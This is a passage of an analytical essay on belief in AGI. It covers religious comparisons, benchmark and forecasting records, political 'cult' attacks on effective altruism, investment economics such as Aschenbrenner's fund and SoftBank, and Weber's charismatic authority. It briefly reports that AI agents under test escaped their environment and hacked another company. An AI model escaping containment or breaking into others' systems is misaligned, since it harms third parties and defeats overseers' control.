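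These cases show that a religion of AI is possible, but not that one runs the frontier companies. The church was tiny, and alarm on a forum over a thought experiment does not amount to a creed. Epstein raises the objection that many people who imagine such things do so jokingly. His more general explanation is that people who fear death want to feel in control of their fate, and technology offers a story large enough to give them that feeling.

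In the MIT Technology Review article *How AGI became the most consequential conspiracy theory of our time* (2025), Will Douglas Heaven, who has reported on AI for over a decade, prefers to compare belief in AGI to a conspiracy theory. He argues that conspiracy theories need a scheme flexible enough to survive disappointment, a hidden truth that believers must uncover, and a hope of salvation. He thinks AGI just about has all three. Nobody agrees on what the term means, so no result can refute it. Insiders also talk as though they know something that outsiders don't. His example is *Situational Awareness*, a 165-page manifesto by the former OpenAI employee Leopold Aschenbrenner.

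Heaven concedes that AGI is "not exactly" a conspiracy and says he doesn't want to dismiss the field's real results. He could have made more of the fact that AI companies publish their own plans, whereas conspiracy theorists accuse other people of having a secret one.

Maréchal (2026) makes the harshest and most recent comparison to religion. *What Policymakers and the Public Need to Know* describes a "cult of AI" among billionaires who want to automate away human labour and replace democracy with rule by the very rich. Maréchal pairs it with the Dark Enlightenment, an anti-democratic movement that began on blogs, and calls the combination technofascism. She admits that until 2025 she thought these ideas too strange to be worth debating, but changed her mind because the people who hold them had gained power. Their power is a reasonable argument for taking the ideas seriously, whether or not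 they are true.

Her description of the belief is less careful. She defines AGI as a class of sentient, all-knowing and all-powerful beings, although OpenAI's definition refers only to economically valuable work. Her main example is Musk, who promised at Davos in 2026 that AI would be smarter than all of humanity within five years. Her argument doesn't apply to the many people who expect AGI but have no interest in uploading their minds.

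### Three different claims

Accounts like these often conflate three claims that need different evidence. The first is that the community resembles a religion in form, with prophets, a shared vocabulary, gatherings and a promised end of the world. The second is that its members believe for reasons other than evidence, such as fear of death or the wish to belong. The third is that the belief is false, and AGI is not coming, or at least not soon.

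In one article, Heaven starts with resemblances to religion, suggests that believers may be picking whatever evidence suits them, and then calls a smarter-than-human machine "a dream, unmoored from reality". The resemblances can't support that conclusion. Konstantin Tsiolkovsky, who published the basic equation of rocket flight in 1903, belonged to the circle of Russian cosmists, whose founder hoped to resurrect the dead and settle them on other planets. The equation is correct despite the wild theology. Critics have also compared environmentalism to a religion, complete with sin and apocalypse, but studying how environmentalists behave can't show whether the planet is warming.

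Resemblance to religion can still be a reason for suspicion, because people have strong motives to accept a belief on weak evidence if it offers them eternal life and a leading part in history. This explanation fits Kurzweil better than Yudkowsky, who has put the chance of catastrophe as high as 99.5% and gets little comfort from it. Epstein could reply that religions have hells too, and that people may enjoy being among the few who see disaster coming.

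Even if critics showed that most believers came to believe in AGI through friendship or fear of death, the belief might still be true. But the number of believers and the strength of their conviction would then be almost no evidence about AGI. An outsider would have to compare what believers have predicted with what happened.

### What the results show

Nobody can test a prediction of AGI while people disagree about what AGI means, but researchers can test narrower predictions. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small interactive games that come without instructions, so a player has to work out the rules and the goal. People can solve all of them. When the ARC Prize Foundation released the test in March 2026, the best frontier model scored 0.5%. In the foundation's later testing, Claude Opus 5 scored 30% in July and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in September.

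The foundation also published a score of 99.9% for Astra the same day. The two scores differ because of the harness, the software that controls what information a model receives and retains. Astra got the higher score with context-management features that OpenAI designed, and the lower one with the standard harness that the foundation uses to compare companies' models. OpenAI called the test saturated. The foundation said it was not claiming that Astra was AGI.

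Progress in mathematics was just as fast. When the research institute Epoch AI launched FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level problems, in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of them. Astra scored 97.6% in September 2026 and then solved the last problem that no AI had solved before. The two scores aren't strictly comparable, because Epoch had meanwhile corrected errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems and reduced Tier 4 from 50 problems to 43, but these changes can't explain so large a rise.

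METR measures how long a task AI models can handle. Its staff time skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and run a model on the same ones. They then fit a curve on which the model's chance of success falls as the human time rises:

P(success) = σ(β(log *h* − log *t*))

*t* is the time a skilled person needs, β sets how steeply the chance of success falls as tasks get longer, and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. When *t* equals *h* the formula gives 50%, so *h* is the model's "50% time horizon". METR's figures were 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, released in 2023; about three and a half hours for GPT-5 in August 2025; and at least 16 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in spring 2026. METR calls values above 16 hours unreliable because its current test set has too few tasks that long, and in March 2026 it corrected a modelling choice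 that had inflated some recent values by up to a fifth.

Forecasts based on this trend depend heavily on the growth rate. The horizon doubled about every seven months in the years to 2025, and later measurements put the doubling time at about four months. Going from 16 hours to one working month, roughly 167 hours, takes a little under three and a half doublings. A model would reach that horizon in the spring of 2027 at the faster rate, and about a year later at the slower one. It would still fail half the time on tasks of that length, and the tasks used in the measurements are much tidier than most jobs.

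These results count against the claim that progress had stalled. Shannon Vallor, a philosopher of technology at the University of Edinburgh, told Heaven in 2025 that "we really don't have any evidence" that AGI is imminent and inevitable. Inevitability is still unproven, but there is now a good deal of evidence that machines are quickly taking on work that recently seemed to require a specialist. It doesn't follow that they can run a company, or that the world will change as fast as the scores have.

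### Predictions with dates

Specific predictions have done worse than the general expectation of rapid progress.

| Prediction | Outcome by autumn 2026 |
|---|---|
| Herbert Simon, 1965: within twenty years machines will do any work a man can do | Missed |
| Musk, April 2024: AI smarter than the smartest human, probably within two years | Missed |
| Amodei, March 2025: AI writing 90% of code within three to six months | Missed |
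| *AI 2027*, April 2025: a detailed forecast of AI progress during 2025 | Partly met |
| Legg, since about 2011: an even chance of human-level AI by 2028 | Open |
| Yudkowsky and Soares, 2025: everyone dies if anyone builds superintelligence | Open |

A month before Musk's deadline, the best models could solve almost none of the ARC-AGI-3 games that ordinary people can finish. Amodei's prediction about code missed its date but was closer on the trend. Anthropic said that Claude wrote over 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026, up from a few percent before February 2025. That figure is self-reported and covers only Anthropic's engineers, while the prediction was about code in general, so it probably makes the prediction look more accurate than it was.

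*AI 2027* is a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and several colleagues, in which AI takes over AI research during 2027. Early in 2026 they graded their predictions for 2025. They judged that progress on quantitative measures had run at about 65% of the pace they had forecast, and that most of their qualitative predictions were on track. They may have graded themselves leniently, especially on the qualitative predictions, but they are unlikely to have made up a figure of 65% to look good. The grading didn't cover the events that made the scenario famous, which come later in its timeline.

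Warnings about how AI systems would behave have also been partly right. Hindustan Times' *Effective altruism is this century's biggest idea*, a leader reprinted from The Economist, calls effective altruists' repeated success in predicting rapid progress impressive. It also notes that many recent safety incidents resemble scenarios their blogs described years ago. In July 2026, for instance, OpenAI disclosed that agents it was testing had escaped their test environment and hacked another company. A critic could fairly ask how many of the blogs' other scenarios never happened, which nobody seems to have counted.

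The predictions that most resemble religion are the ones nobody can check yet, such as human extinction, the end of disease, and an economy that no longer needs human workers. A model's score on mathematics problems is some evidence of whether it could help bring these about, but very little evidence of whether it would turn against people.

### What experts expect

Specialists disagree widely about timing. In 2025 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, the field's main scientific society, published a survey of 475 people, most of them academics. About 76% thought that scaling up existing methods was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. The question covered only that approach, though critics often cite the figure as evidence against AGI in general. The survey also predates the results from 2026.

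The wording of a question can change AI researchers' forecasts by decades. In 2023 AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, surveyed 2,778 people who had published at leading AI conferences. Their combined forecast was a 50% chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047, but their forecast for when machines could fully take over every occupation was 2116. Anything that can do every task could presumably do every job, so the 69-year gap suggests that many respondents had no settled view.

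The Forecasting Research Institute put similar questions to a panel of experts in April and May 2026, defining AGI as AI that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree AGI existed before 2100 and, if it did arrive by then, expected it around 2050. Superforecasters, people with an outstanding record of predicting world events, said 2047. The institute has said that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert substantially underestimates progress.

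Expecting AGI at some point this century is common among experts, so that belief alone doesn't show that someone belongs to a sect. Most people at The Curve seemed to assume it would come within a few years, which is a minority view among experts, judging by the panel's answers. But the experts' forecasting record gives believers some reason to discount those answers.

### When a date passes

Writers on failed predictions usually cite *When Prophecy Fails* (1956), by the psychologists Leon Festinger, Henry Riecken and Stanley Schachter. They and their assistants secretly joined a small group around Dorothy Martin, a woman near Chicago who expected a flood to destroy much of the world on 21 December 1954 and flying saucers to rescue her followers. According to the book, when neither came, the committed members believed more strongly than before and began seeking converts. Festinger attributed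 this to cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of holding conflicting beliefs, which he thought members could relieve by winning over other people.

The historical record appears to be quite different from the account in *When Prophecy Fails*. Thomas Kelly examined newly unsealed papers for *Debunking "When Prophecy Fails"* (Journal of the History of the Behavioral Sciences, 2025) and found that the group had sought converts well before the predicted date, and that afterwards Martin recanted and her followers soon dispersed. The researchers had also interfered. They fabricated psychic messages, and Riecken posed as a spiritual authority and later admitted that he had "precipitated" the study's climax. Kelly argues that the researchers knew their central claims were false.

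His findings don't show that believers always give up. The American preacher William Miller predicted that Christ would return in 1844, and when that didn't happen, some of his followers reinterpreted the date and founded a church that still exists. But Festinger's book is no longer good evidence that failure usually strengthens belief, and it is a poor basis for predicting how people at OpenAI or Anthropic will behave in 2028.

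Heaven's more recent example is from the summer of 2025, when GPT-5 disappointed many enthusiasts and they moved their dates back rather than doubt that AGI was coming. He also talked to Jeremy Cohen, who studied a community in Arizona whose members believed they were immortal. When some of them died, the others concluded that the dead must have done something wrong. The comparison is a little unfair, because a sensible forecaster would also move a date back after slow progress. Kokotajlo did so in late 2025, when he said things were going somewhat slower than in *AI 2027* and gave "around 2030" as his new estimate. Legg, by contrast, has kept roughly the same date for over a decade.

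How much a missed date should count against someone depends on the probability they gave. Suppose a believer puts the chance of AGI by the end of 2027 at 80% and a sceptic puts it at 5%. If the year ends without AGI, the evidence favours the sceptic by 0.95 to 0.20, or nearly five to one. If the believer had said 30%, it would favour the sceptic by only about 1.4 to one. A single missed date is weak evidence against believers who give modest probabilities, though several would add up to stronger evidence. Moving their dates earlier after good results as well as later after bad ones, and saying in advance what would persuade them that they were wrong, would suggest that they are responding to evidence.

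### "Cult" as a political label

The White House memo that portrayed effective altruism as cultish began circulating in September 2026. Curi and Caputo (2026), in *Trump allies open new front on Anthropic CEO*, report that a political adviser to Trump who doesn't work at the White House wrote it. The adviser wrote that the movement "built the AI-doom pipeline" and puts "shrimp over families", a reference to some members' concern for animals. The adviser also named Dario and Daniela Amodei among the people who built the network and called their connections "The Anthropic knot".

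The memo was part of a campaign. In November 2025 Roytburg (2025) reported in Fortune that David Sacks, then the president's AI adviser, blamed public distrust of AI on a $1 billion plot by a "Doomer Industrial Complex". The attacks intensified after Amodei and other executives called for slower development in September 2026. Scribner (2026), in *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman*, reports that the Pentagon posted "Americanism, not effective altruism" while Trump called the idea of an AI takeover a hoax. Gold (2026), in *Behind the Trump administration’s pro-AI meme campaign*, also found that the administration cast effective altruists as the enemy. Yáñez-Richards (2026), in *Qué es el altruismo eficaz, su nexo con la IA*, reports that Shyam Sankar, chief technology officer of the defence contractor Palantir, compared the preoccupation with AI safety to Marxism-Leninism.

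The memo's history of effective altruism is shaky. The philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill started the movement at Oxford in 2009, and Dario and Daniela Amodei both reject the label. Time did find deep ties between the movement and Anthropic's early staff and funders, but Open Philanthropy, part of the same network, reportedly gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017. Sources told Curi and Caputo that Trump's surrogates see Dario Amodei as an easy target because of his politics and his focus on safety.

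A week before Axios published the memo's contents, Maréchal had used the word "cult" for people who want to build AGI as fast as possible. The adviser used it against people who want to slow down. Andreessen had done the same earlier in the year, when he accused "an apocalypse cult" of radicalizing the man charged with throwing a Molotov cocktail at Altman's gate. The label can be used equally well against either side because it describes the people without addressing whether AI is dangerous.

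*How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Forlini, 2026) presents the attacks as a way to discredit wider anxiety about AI before it leads to legislation. The philosopher Peter Singer, whose work inspired the movement, at first took the Pentagon's post for satire. In *La guerra equivocada de Trump contra el altruismo eficaz*, he responds mainly by citing the movement's charity work, including the charity evaluator GiveWell's estimate that donations to the organizations it recommends will save over 340,000 lives. That is a good reply to the charge that effective altruists don't care about people, but, like the point about shrimp, it has no bearing on whether they are right about AI.

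The campaign may not have worked. Forlini cites a Politico poll in which 63% of Americans saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity, and reports that hostility to AI seems to have grown since the attacks began. Zachary Robinson, head of the Centre for Effective Altruism, said in Khaleej Times' *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (2026) that people had become curious about the movement. It is hard to know how much the campaign contributed to either change, because in the same months the public was reading about AI agents breaking into other companies' computers.

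## How expectations of AGI attract investment

Political attacks on believers in AGI have not put investors off. Anthropic's enormous share sale in November 2026 came two months after the White House memo began to circulate. Buyers did not have to believe in AGI, because Anthropic also has fast-growing sales. But investors were backing AI companies in the expectation of AGI long before those companies had much to sell, and sociologists had already studied how expectations attract investment in other technologies.

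### Promises that become requirements

*Promising technology* (van Lente, 1993) argues that people turn promises about a technology into requirements they then have to meet. Someone makes a broad promise, which attracts interest. Funders, engineers and regulators translate it into specific targets and provide money and time to work on them. At each milestone they compare the results with the promise, then strengthen, weaken or abandon it. If they continue, the cycle starts again with a revised promise and often more money. By then the work seems necessary, because a company that ignores the target appears to be falling behind. One of van Lente's examples was the worldwide race to develop high-definition television.

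Joly and Le Renard (2021) observe that promises about a new technology make it look necessary and bring many people's expectations into line. AGI fits this pattern quite well. In 2020 OpenAI researchers showed that language models improved predictably as they grew. Others took this as a promise that larger models would keep becoming more capable, which created a need for computing power. ChatGPT's success in late 2022 looked like a milestone towards fulfilling that promise, and Microsoft announced a $10 billion partnership with OpenAI weeks later. A rival now needs enormous data centres to be taken seriously, whether or not its chief executive believes in AGI.

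Beckert's *Imagined Futures* (2016) examines how investors and companies make decisions. They can't calculate the odds of something that has never happened, so they rely on what he calls "fictional expectations". An earlier article, also titled *Imagined futures*, defines these as a mental picture of a future state of the world, together with beliefs about what would bring it about. An expectation can be fictional in this sense and still prove correct, as when a new restaurant does as well as its business plan predicted.

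*The consequences of our expectations* (Carrigan, 2019) lists four effects of fictional expectations from Beckert's book, the first of which is coordination. A chip maker, an electricity company and an AI laboratory will each invest sooner if they expect the others to invest. They also depend on one another, so if one loses confidence, the others may have built too much.

### Deep hype

Most hype is short-lived. Investors rush in before an opportunity closes, and many are then disappointed. In *Comparing technological hype cycles* (2013), van Lente, Spitters and Peine studied internet telephony, gene therapy and high-temperature superconductors, and found that the details differ a lot between technologies. In *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (2025), Belsunces Gonçalves argues that AGI belongs to a separate category, "deep hype", which promises to transform civilisation in a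 future so distant and undefined that hardly anyone can check the promises now.

Deep hype depends on two groups of uncertainties. The four "constitutive" ones concern AGI itself: what it is, what people would use it for, when it will arrive and how it would make money. The five "consequential" ones concern its effects: who would govern it, what would happen to jobs and prices, which countries would gain power, whether humanity would survive, and what its developers are morally obliged to do. This vagueness helps raise money because an investor who wants new medicines and a government that wants military superiority can support the same project.

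In 2019 Altman said that OpenAI had no idea how it would earn revenue, and that it planned to build a generally intelligent system and ask it how to give investors a return. OpenAI later advised investors in its for-profit arm to view their investment "in the spirit of a donation", because it might be difficult to know what role money would play after AGI.

Venture capitalists, who fund young companies in the hope that a few will grow enormously, are used to uncertainty. Belsunces Gonçalves says they speculate in four ways:

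- **Imaginatively**, by guessing which industries will exist and telling a story about them.
- **Financially**, by funding companies that have no profits but might grow very quickly.
- **Technologically**, by betting on things that nobody has built yet.
- **Ethically**, by presenting their investments as a way to protect humanity's future, so that taking extreme risks looks like a duty.

The last of these seems most distinctive of AGI. Few people who invest in a food-delivery company think they are helping humanity to survive.

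Belsunces Gonçalves calls the paper theoretical. It draws on public statements by AGI leaders and doesn't measure what persuaded investors, so it can explain why AGI might attract money, but not how much was invested for that reason. For instance, it suggests that predicted dates for AGI often shift with funding cycles, which could be tested by comparing the two. It also assumes that AGI is not technically feasible. An accurate forecast of AGI would attract money too, and the theory can't be used to distinguish it from a false one.

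### What a small probability is worth

An investor can rationally pay a great deal for a company that will probably never build AGI. If AGI would be worth $50 trillion to the company that built it, an investor who gives a company a 1% chance of doing so would value that chance at $500 billion before discounting. Raising the estimate to 2% would double the value to $1 trillion, even if the company's revenue hadn't changed.

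A payoff in the distant future is worth less than the same payoff today, because the investor could earn a return elsewhere in the meantime. The usual formula is:

value = *p* × *X* / (1 + *r*)^*T*

*p* is the probability of success, *X* the payoff, *T* the number of years until it comes and *r* the discount rate, or the yearly return the investor could get elsewhere. For a $50 trillion payoff in ten years, the formula gives these values:

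| Probability | No discounting | 5% a year | 10% a year | 20% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | $50 billion | $31 billion | $19 billion | $8 billion |
| 1% | $500 billion | $307 billion | $193 billion | $81 billion |
| 2% | $1,000 billion | $614 billion | $386 billion | $162 billion |
| 5% | $2,500 billion | $1,535 billion | $964 billion | $404 billion |

The results range from $8 billion to $2.5 trillion, although every cell assumes the same payoff on the same date. The discount rate matters more when the payoff is further away. Raising it from 10% to 11% cuts the value of a payoff in ten years by about 9%, and of one in twenty years by about 17%. At a 10% discount rate, expecting AGI in five years instead of ten raises the value of a 1% chance from $193 billion to $310 billion, about the same as raising the probability to 1.6%. The timelines that believers debate so much therefore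 directly affect what a company seems to be worth.

Waiting does little to show which investor was right. Ten years without AGI would favour the 1% estimate over the 2% one by only about 1.01 to one (0.99 to 0.98), although the two differed by $500 billion before discounting. Investors could learn more from results along the way, but only if they agreed beforehand which results would count. And supporters of a failed technology can always say it needed more support. Pesch (2019), in *Democracy versus innovation*, writes that they blame too little money, too much legislation or a society that wasn't ready.

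The calculation has other weaknesses. The $50 trillion is an assumption, and competitors or governments might take most of it. If an investor uses a 20% discount rate because most young companies fail, also multiplying by 1% would count that risk twice. Shareholders can't lose more than they put in, however much harm a company does, so the calculation largely ignores what happens to everyone else if AGI goes badly.

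Investors who think the first company to reach AGI will take most of the payoff have a reason to back the leaders rather than spread their money. Belief in AGI can therefore concentrate capital in a few companies before any of them has reached AGI.

### Aschenbrenner's fund

Leopold Aschenbrenner's manifesto *Situational Awareness* argued in 2024 that AGI could arrive within years. That year he founded a hedge fund of the same name, despite having no professional investing experience, according to The Straits Times' *Who is Leopold Aschenbrenner and why is Wall Street watching*. The blog post *situational awareness lp* (Kiankyars, 2026), based on filings and websites of the fund, identifies the fund's anchor investors as Patrick and John Collison, founders of the payments company Stripe, and the technology investors Nat Friedman and Daniel Gross. By October 2025 the fund had grown to $1.5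 billion, according to *How a 23-year-old former OpenAI researcher turned a viral AI prophecy* (Goldman, 2025).

Aschenbrenner owned a stake in Anthropic, but companies that build AI models were not his main bet. Fortune (2026) reported in March that he was betting on shortages of electricity and computing power, and that his largest disclosed holding was the fuel-cell company Bloom Energy. Suppliers of electricity and computing power profit whichever laboratory wins, and they also profit if the laboratories build enormous data centres but AGI never comes. The fund's success was therefore evidence of demand for data centres rather than evidence that AGI was coming.

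The fund's size is hard to determine. *Every Position in Leopold Aschenbrenner's Q1 2026 13F* (2026) gives a total of $13.68 billion for the positions he disclosed to regulators at the end of March, but $8.46 billion of that was the face value of put options on most of the big AI chip companies. Put options gain value when share prices fall.

Aschenbrenner's fund gained 270% after fees in the first five months of 2026, then nearly collapsed in July. *The power couple of AI is getting married in Carmel* (Roytburg, 2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that he had borrowed three to four dollars for every dollar of capital. An investor who borrows three dollars for each of their own loses everything if their holdings fall by 25%. In July, traders worried that companies were spending heavily on AI infrastructure without clear returns, and some of the shares he favoured fell by 30%. Rivals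 worked out what he owned and bet against it. His banks demanded more collateral, and selling shares to provide it pushed prices down further.

On 30 July the investment firm Citadel bought most of his publicly traded holdings for over 10% less than their market value. He told investors that the fund had lost 67% in July but was still up 80% for the year, which means it had multiplied their money more than fivefold by the end of June. Roytburg puts the fund at $45 billion before the collapse and $10 billion after. Entrepreneur's *This 24-Year-Old Hedge Fund Prodigy Was Called the ‘Nostradamus of AI’*, relying on the New York Times, gives about $30 billion and $8 billion. These are press figures, not audited ones.

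Aschenbrenner's banks wanted collateral within days, while AGI may be years away, so he also had to be right about what other investors would think in the meantime. The collapse was therefore not evidence against AGI. *Leopold Aschenbrenner's AI fund lost most of its value* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the fund returned to the market a week later with a $400 million bet. In November, Hedgeweek's *Aschenbrenner plots Situational Awareness relaunch* reported that he was considering borrowing to trade again.

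Aschenbrenner also belongs to the community that spreads belief in AGI. He worked at the FTX Future Fund, where he met Avital Balwit, now Dario Amodei's chief of staff. They married the week FTX collapsed. He had also hosted happy hours for researchers from OpenAI and Anthropic.

### SoftBank and OpenAI

Masayoshi Son, founder of the Japanese investment group SoftBank, told shareholders in June 2024 that he had been born to bring about artificial superintelligence, which he described as 10,000 times smarter than people. In April 2025 SoftBank led a funding round of up to $40 billion that valued OpenAI at $300 billion. Belsunces Gonçalves calls this the largest round a private technology start-up had ever raised. That autumn SoftBank sold its entire stake in Nvidia for $5.8 billion while raising money for its AI investments.

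Son was sincere, but he was also careful about terms. When SoftBank announced the deal, it said it could cut the total to $20 billion if OpenAI failed to restructure its business by the end of the year. Half the money therefore depended on OpenAI's legal form, which affected what investors would own. The announcement set no comparable test of progress towards superintelligence.

OpenAI's valuation rose to $852 billion in March 2026 and to $1.25 trillion in November. Such gains mostly show that later investors were willing to pay more, though early investors can cite them as proof of good judgement. A higher price can also persuade some people that AGI must be close, and they then bid the price up again.

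SoftBank is also a partner in Stargate, a $500 billion plan to build data centres for OpenAI. President Trump endorsed the plan, and government endorsement can make a private company's bet look like a national goal. This makes Stargate a good example of what scholars call a "sociotechnical imaginary", a vision of a desirable technological future that institutions support and perform in public.

### SpaceX's $26.5 trillion market

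SpaceX's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) offered investors about 556 million shares at an expected $135 each, or roughly $75 billion in total. Reuters' *SpaceX conquered the stars, now eyes bigger opportunity in AI* (2026) first reported that the company estimated its total addressable market, the revenue it would earn if it captured every market it hopes to enter, at $28.5 trillion. AI makes up $26.5 trillion of that, mostly from selling software to businesses, according to Bloomberg Government's *SpaceX Joins Battle for Control of $26.5 Trillion AI Market* (2026).

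SpaceX's AI business, which includes the social network X, had revenue of $3.2 billion and an operating loss of $6.4 billion in 2025. The company's profits come from Starlink, its satellite internet service. SpaceX also spent $12.7 billion on AI infrastructure and equipment in 2025, and $7.7 billion in the first quarter of 2026. Morningstar's *SpaceX's IPO filing* notes that SpaceX's cash fell from $24.75 billion to $15.85 billion in that quarter.

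Maréchal argues that much of SpaceX's pitch depends on the claim that AGI or superintelligence is close. This goes further than the registration statement's summary, in which SpaceX promises "an age of abundance" from AI, satellites and space travel. The glossary defines a "Kardashev Type II" civilisation, one that uses all the energy of its star, but has no entry for AGI. Still, her reading has some basis, because it is hard to see how AI could become a $26.5 trillion market, not far below the annual output of the United States, unless machines did a large share of today's office work. That would come close to OpenAI's definition of AGI.

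The Oman Observer points out that an addressable market is not a revenue forecast, and SpaceX told investors not to rely too heavily on its market estimates. Reuters' *SpaceX says unproven AI space data centers may not be commercially viable* (2026) reported the company's warning that its planned data centres in space might never be commercially viable, though American law requires companies to list such risks. In September the stock market valued SpaceX at over $2 trillion, more than 100 times its 2025 revenue. Investors were also buying the world's leading rocket company, so the price isn't a measure of what they thought AGI was worth.

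### Suppliers that fund their customers

In November 2025, Microsoft agreed to invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic, and Nvidia agreed to invest up to $10 billion. Under the same agreement, Anthropic promised to buy $30 billion of computing capacity from Microsoft, running on Nvidia's chips. Microsoft's 2023 partnership with OpenAI also combined funding with computing infrastructure.

An example shows why such deals worry some investors. A chip company invests $10 billion in an AI laboratory, which spends it all on chips that cost $3 billion to make. The chip company gets its money back, reports $10 billion in sales and owns $10 billion of the laboratory's shares, at a net cost of $3 billion. Other investors may see the sales as independent evidence of demand, although the seller provided the money. If the laboratory fails, the chip company loses both its investment and a customer. Makers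 of telephone equipment suffered similar losses around 2001, when customers they had lent to went bankrupt.

Such deals probably don't account for most of the boom. Fortune's *Nvidia doubled its quarterly revenue to $96 billion and crushes estimates* (2026) reports that Nvidia's data-centre sales reached $89 billion in the three months to July 2026, far more than its $10 billion investment in Anthropic could have generated. But Anthropic has committed to buying some of its computing power from its own shareholders, so trouble at one company could quickly spread to the others.

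### Are investors just following revenue?

Investment in these companies may not require belief in AGI, because their sales are growing very fast. Sales are usually measured by run rate, which is revenue from a recent period, often a month, scaled up to a year. The figure is unaudited and can mislead if customers leave or the period was unusually good.

The OpenAI figures below come from Sherwood News' *OpenAI’s ARR reached over $20 billion in 2025, CFO says* (2026) and Axios' *OpenAI's annual recurring revenue nears $70B* (2026). The Anthropic figure comes from Reuters' *Anthropic revenue run rate tops $65 billion, source says* (2026). The capital spending totals come from the Financial Times, as reported in Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026* (2026).

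| Measure | Amount | Status |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, run rate in 2025 | Over $20 billion | Company statement, unaudited |
| OpenAI, September 2026 | Nearly $70 billion | Unnamed sources, unaudited |
| Anthropic, end of July 2026 | Over $65 billion | One unnamed source, unaudited |
| SpaceX's AI business, revenue in 2025 | $3.2 billion | Audited accounts |
| Capital spending by Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft, 2025 | About $410 billion | Press total from company reports |
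| The same four companies, planned for 2026 | About $725 billion | Plans from spring 2026; Alphabet and Amazon later raised theirs |

The fall in OpenAI's valuation multiple supports the revenue explanation. In April 2025 investors valued the company at about 50 times its 2024 revenue run rate of $6 billion. In November 2026 they valued it at about 18 times its September run rate. Even if the true run rate was closer to the $40 billion reported in August, the multiple had fallen to about 31. If growing belief in AGI had driven the price, the multiple should probably have risen. This is only moderate evidence, because multiples usually fall as a company matures.

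Investors can also justify Anthropic's $2 trillion valuation without assuming AGI. For shareholders to earn 10% a year, the company must be worth about $3.2 trillion in five years. If investors then value it at 25 times its annual profit and its profit margin is 25%, it will need about $515 billion in annual revenue, which is eight times its July run rate and more than Alphabet's 2025 revenue. This forecast is very ambitious, but an extremely successful software company could meet it without building a machine that does most of the world's work.

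Capital spending is harder to explain with current sales. The four companies planned to spend over five times the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic. Some of the new data centres serve other customers and the companies' own products, and profits from advertising and older cloud services can pay for much of the construction. But the plans make sense only if demand for AI keeps growing quickly.

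Many companies are buying more AI before they can show that it makes them money. In *The state of AI in 2026*, McKinsey reported that 40% of companies with over $1 billion in revenue were scaling up their use of AI agents, compared with 27% a year earlier. But the share of companies reporting any effect on operating profit stayed at 37%. The figures are self-reported, and the benefits may have grown among the 37%. New technology also often takes years to pay off.

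AI companies' revenue depends partly on expectations about AI. Start-ups pay for AI models with money from venture capitalists, and some managers buy AI tools because they are afraid of falling behind, so part of what looks like ordinary demand may reflect those expectations.

### How to tell the motives apart

Investors can act on belief in AGI, on revenue or on fear of missing out, and many probably act on all three. A fund manager who doubts AGI may still buy Anthropic's shares because clients will complain if the shares double and every competitor owns them. Index funds buy the shares of large listed companies automatically, whatever their managers believe about AGI.

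Researchers could start by comparing how share prices respond to different kinds of news. If investors care mainly about AGI, prices should jump when a model does something new, even if it brings in no extra sales. If they care mainly about revenue, prices should respond more to company results. There is some evidence that revenue matters more from July 2026, when AI shares fell because traders doubted that the spending would pay off, even though models' scores on difficult tests were rising quickly. Forced selling by Aschenbrenner and others made the fall worse, which weakens this evidence.

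Fear of missing out should be visible in the timing of deals. Investors driven by it would commit money soon after a competitor did, without waiting for new evidence about the technology or its sales, and stop when the competitor stopped. Contract terms could also indicate investors' motives. An investor who believes in AGI might accept a long wait and no dividends in return for a larger share of a distant payoff, while one interested in revenue would want payments or rights tied to sales.

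Economists have also looked beyond AI companies, to interest rates, for evidence of whether markets expect AGI. In *Transformative AI, existential risk, and real interest rates*, Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and J. Zachary Mazlish argued that people would save less if they expected AI to make them much richer or kill them within a few decades. Inflation-adjusted long-term interest rates would then rise. In 2023 they judged that rates were too low for markets to be expecting either outcome soon. High rates would be harder to interpret, because they could also result from companies borrowing heavily to build data centres for ordinary customers.

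## How founders win the loyalty of staff and the public

AI companies use investors' money to pay researchers very well, but rivals can usually match the salaries. Pay alone did not seem to explain what happened in November 2023, when OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman and nearly all of the company's staff threatened to leave unless he came back. Many observers attributed this to his personal hold over them. The German sociologist Max Weber called this kind of hold charismatic authority, and his description is precise enough to compare with the events at OpenAI.

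### Weber's three types of authority

Weber (1922), in *The Theory of Social and Economic Organization*, asked why people obey commands. Habit, affection and self-interest all play a part, but he thought no lasting system of authority could rely on them alone. People also have to believe that the person in charge has a right to command, and Weber distinguished three sources of that belief:

| Type | Why people obey | Example |
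|---|---|---|
| Legal | Rules give the holder of an office the right to command | An elected president |
| Traditional | Custom has long given this person or family the right to command | The patriarch of a clan |
| Charismatic | They believe that the leader has exceptional gifts | A prophet or war hero |

Most organisations mix the three kinds of authority. The chief executive of an AI company has legal authority because a board appointed them and can remove them. They may also have charismatic authority.

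For Weber, charisma depended on how followers regard a leader, whatever the leader is really like, whereas in ordinary speech it means charm. He counted Joseph Smith, the founder of Mormonism, as a probable example while allowing that Smith might have been a swindler. *Charisma disenchanted* (2013) develops this reading and argues that charismatic authority comes more from followers' recognition than from a leader's magnetism. This helps explain how Altman could have such authority even though, according to Engadget's *The jury in the OpenAI case has ruled against Elon Musk*, he came across as meek in court in 2026.

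A charismatic leader needs a mission that followers feel a duty to serve, and the followers have to recognise the leader as the right person to carry it out. The leader also has to keep supplying proof, which was originally a miracle and later a victory or some other success. If the leader goes too long without success, and above all if the followers stop benefiting, the leader's authority will probably disappear. Weber's example was the emperor of China, who might have to do public penance or even abdicate after a flood or a drought.

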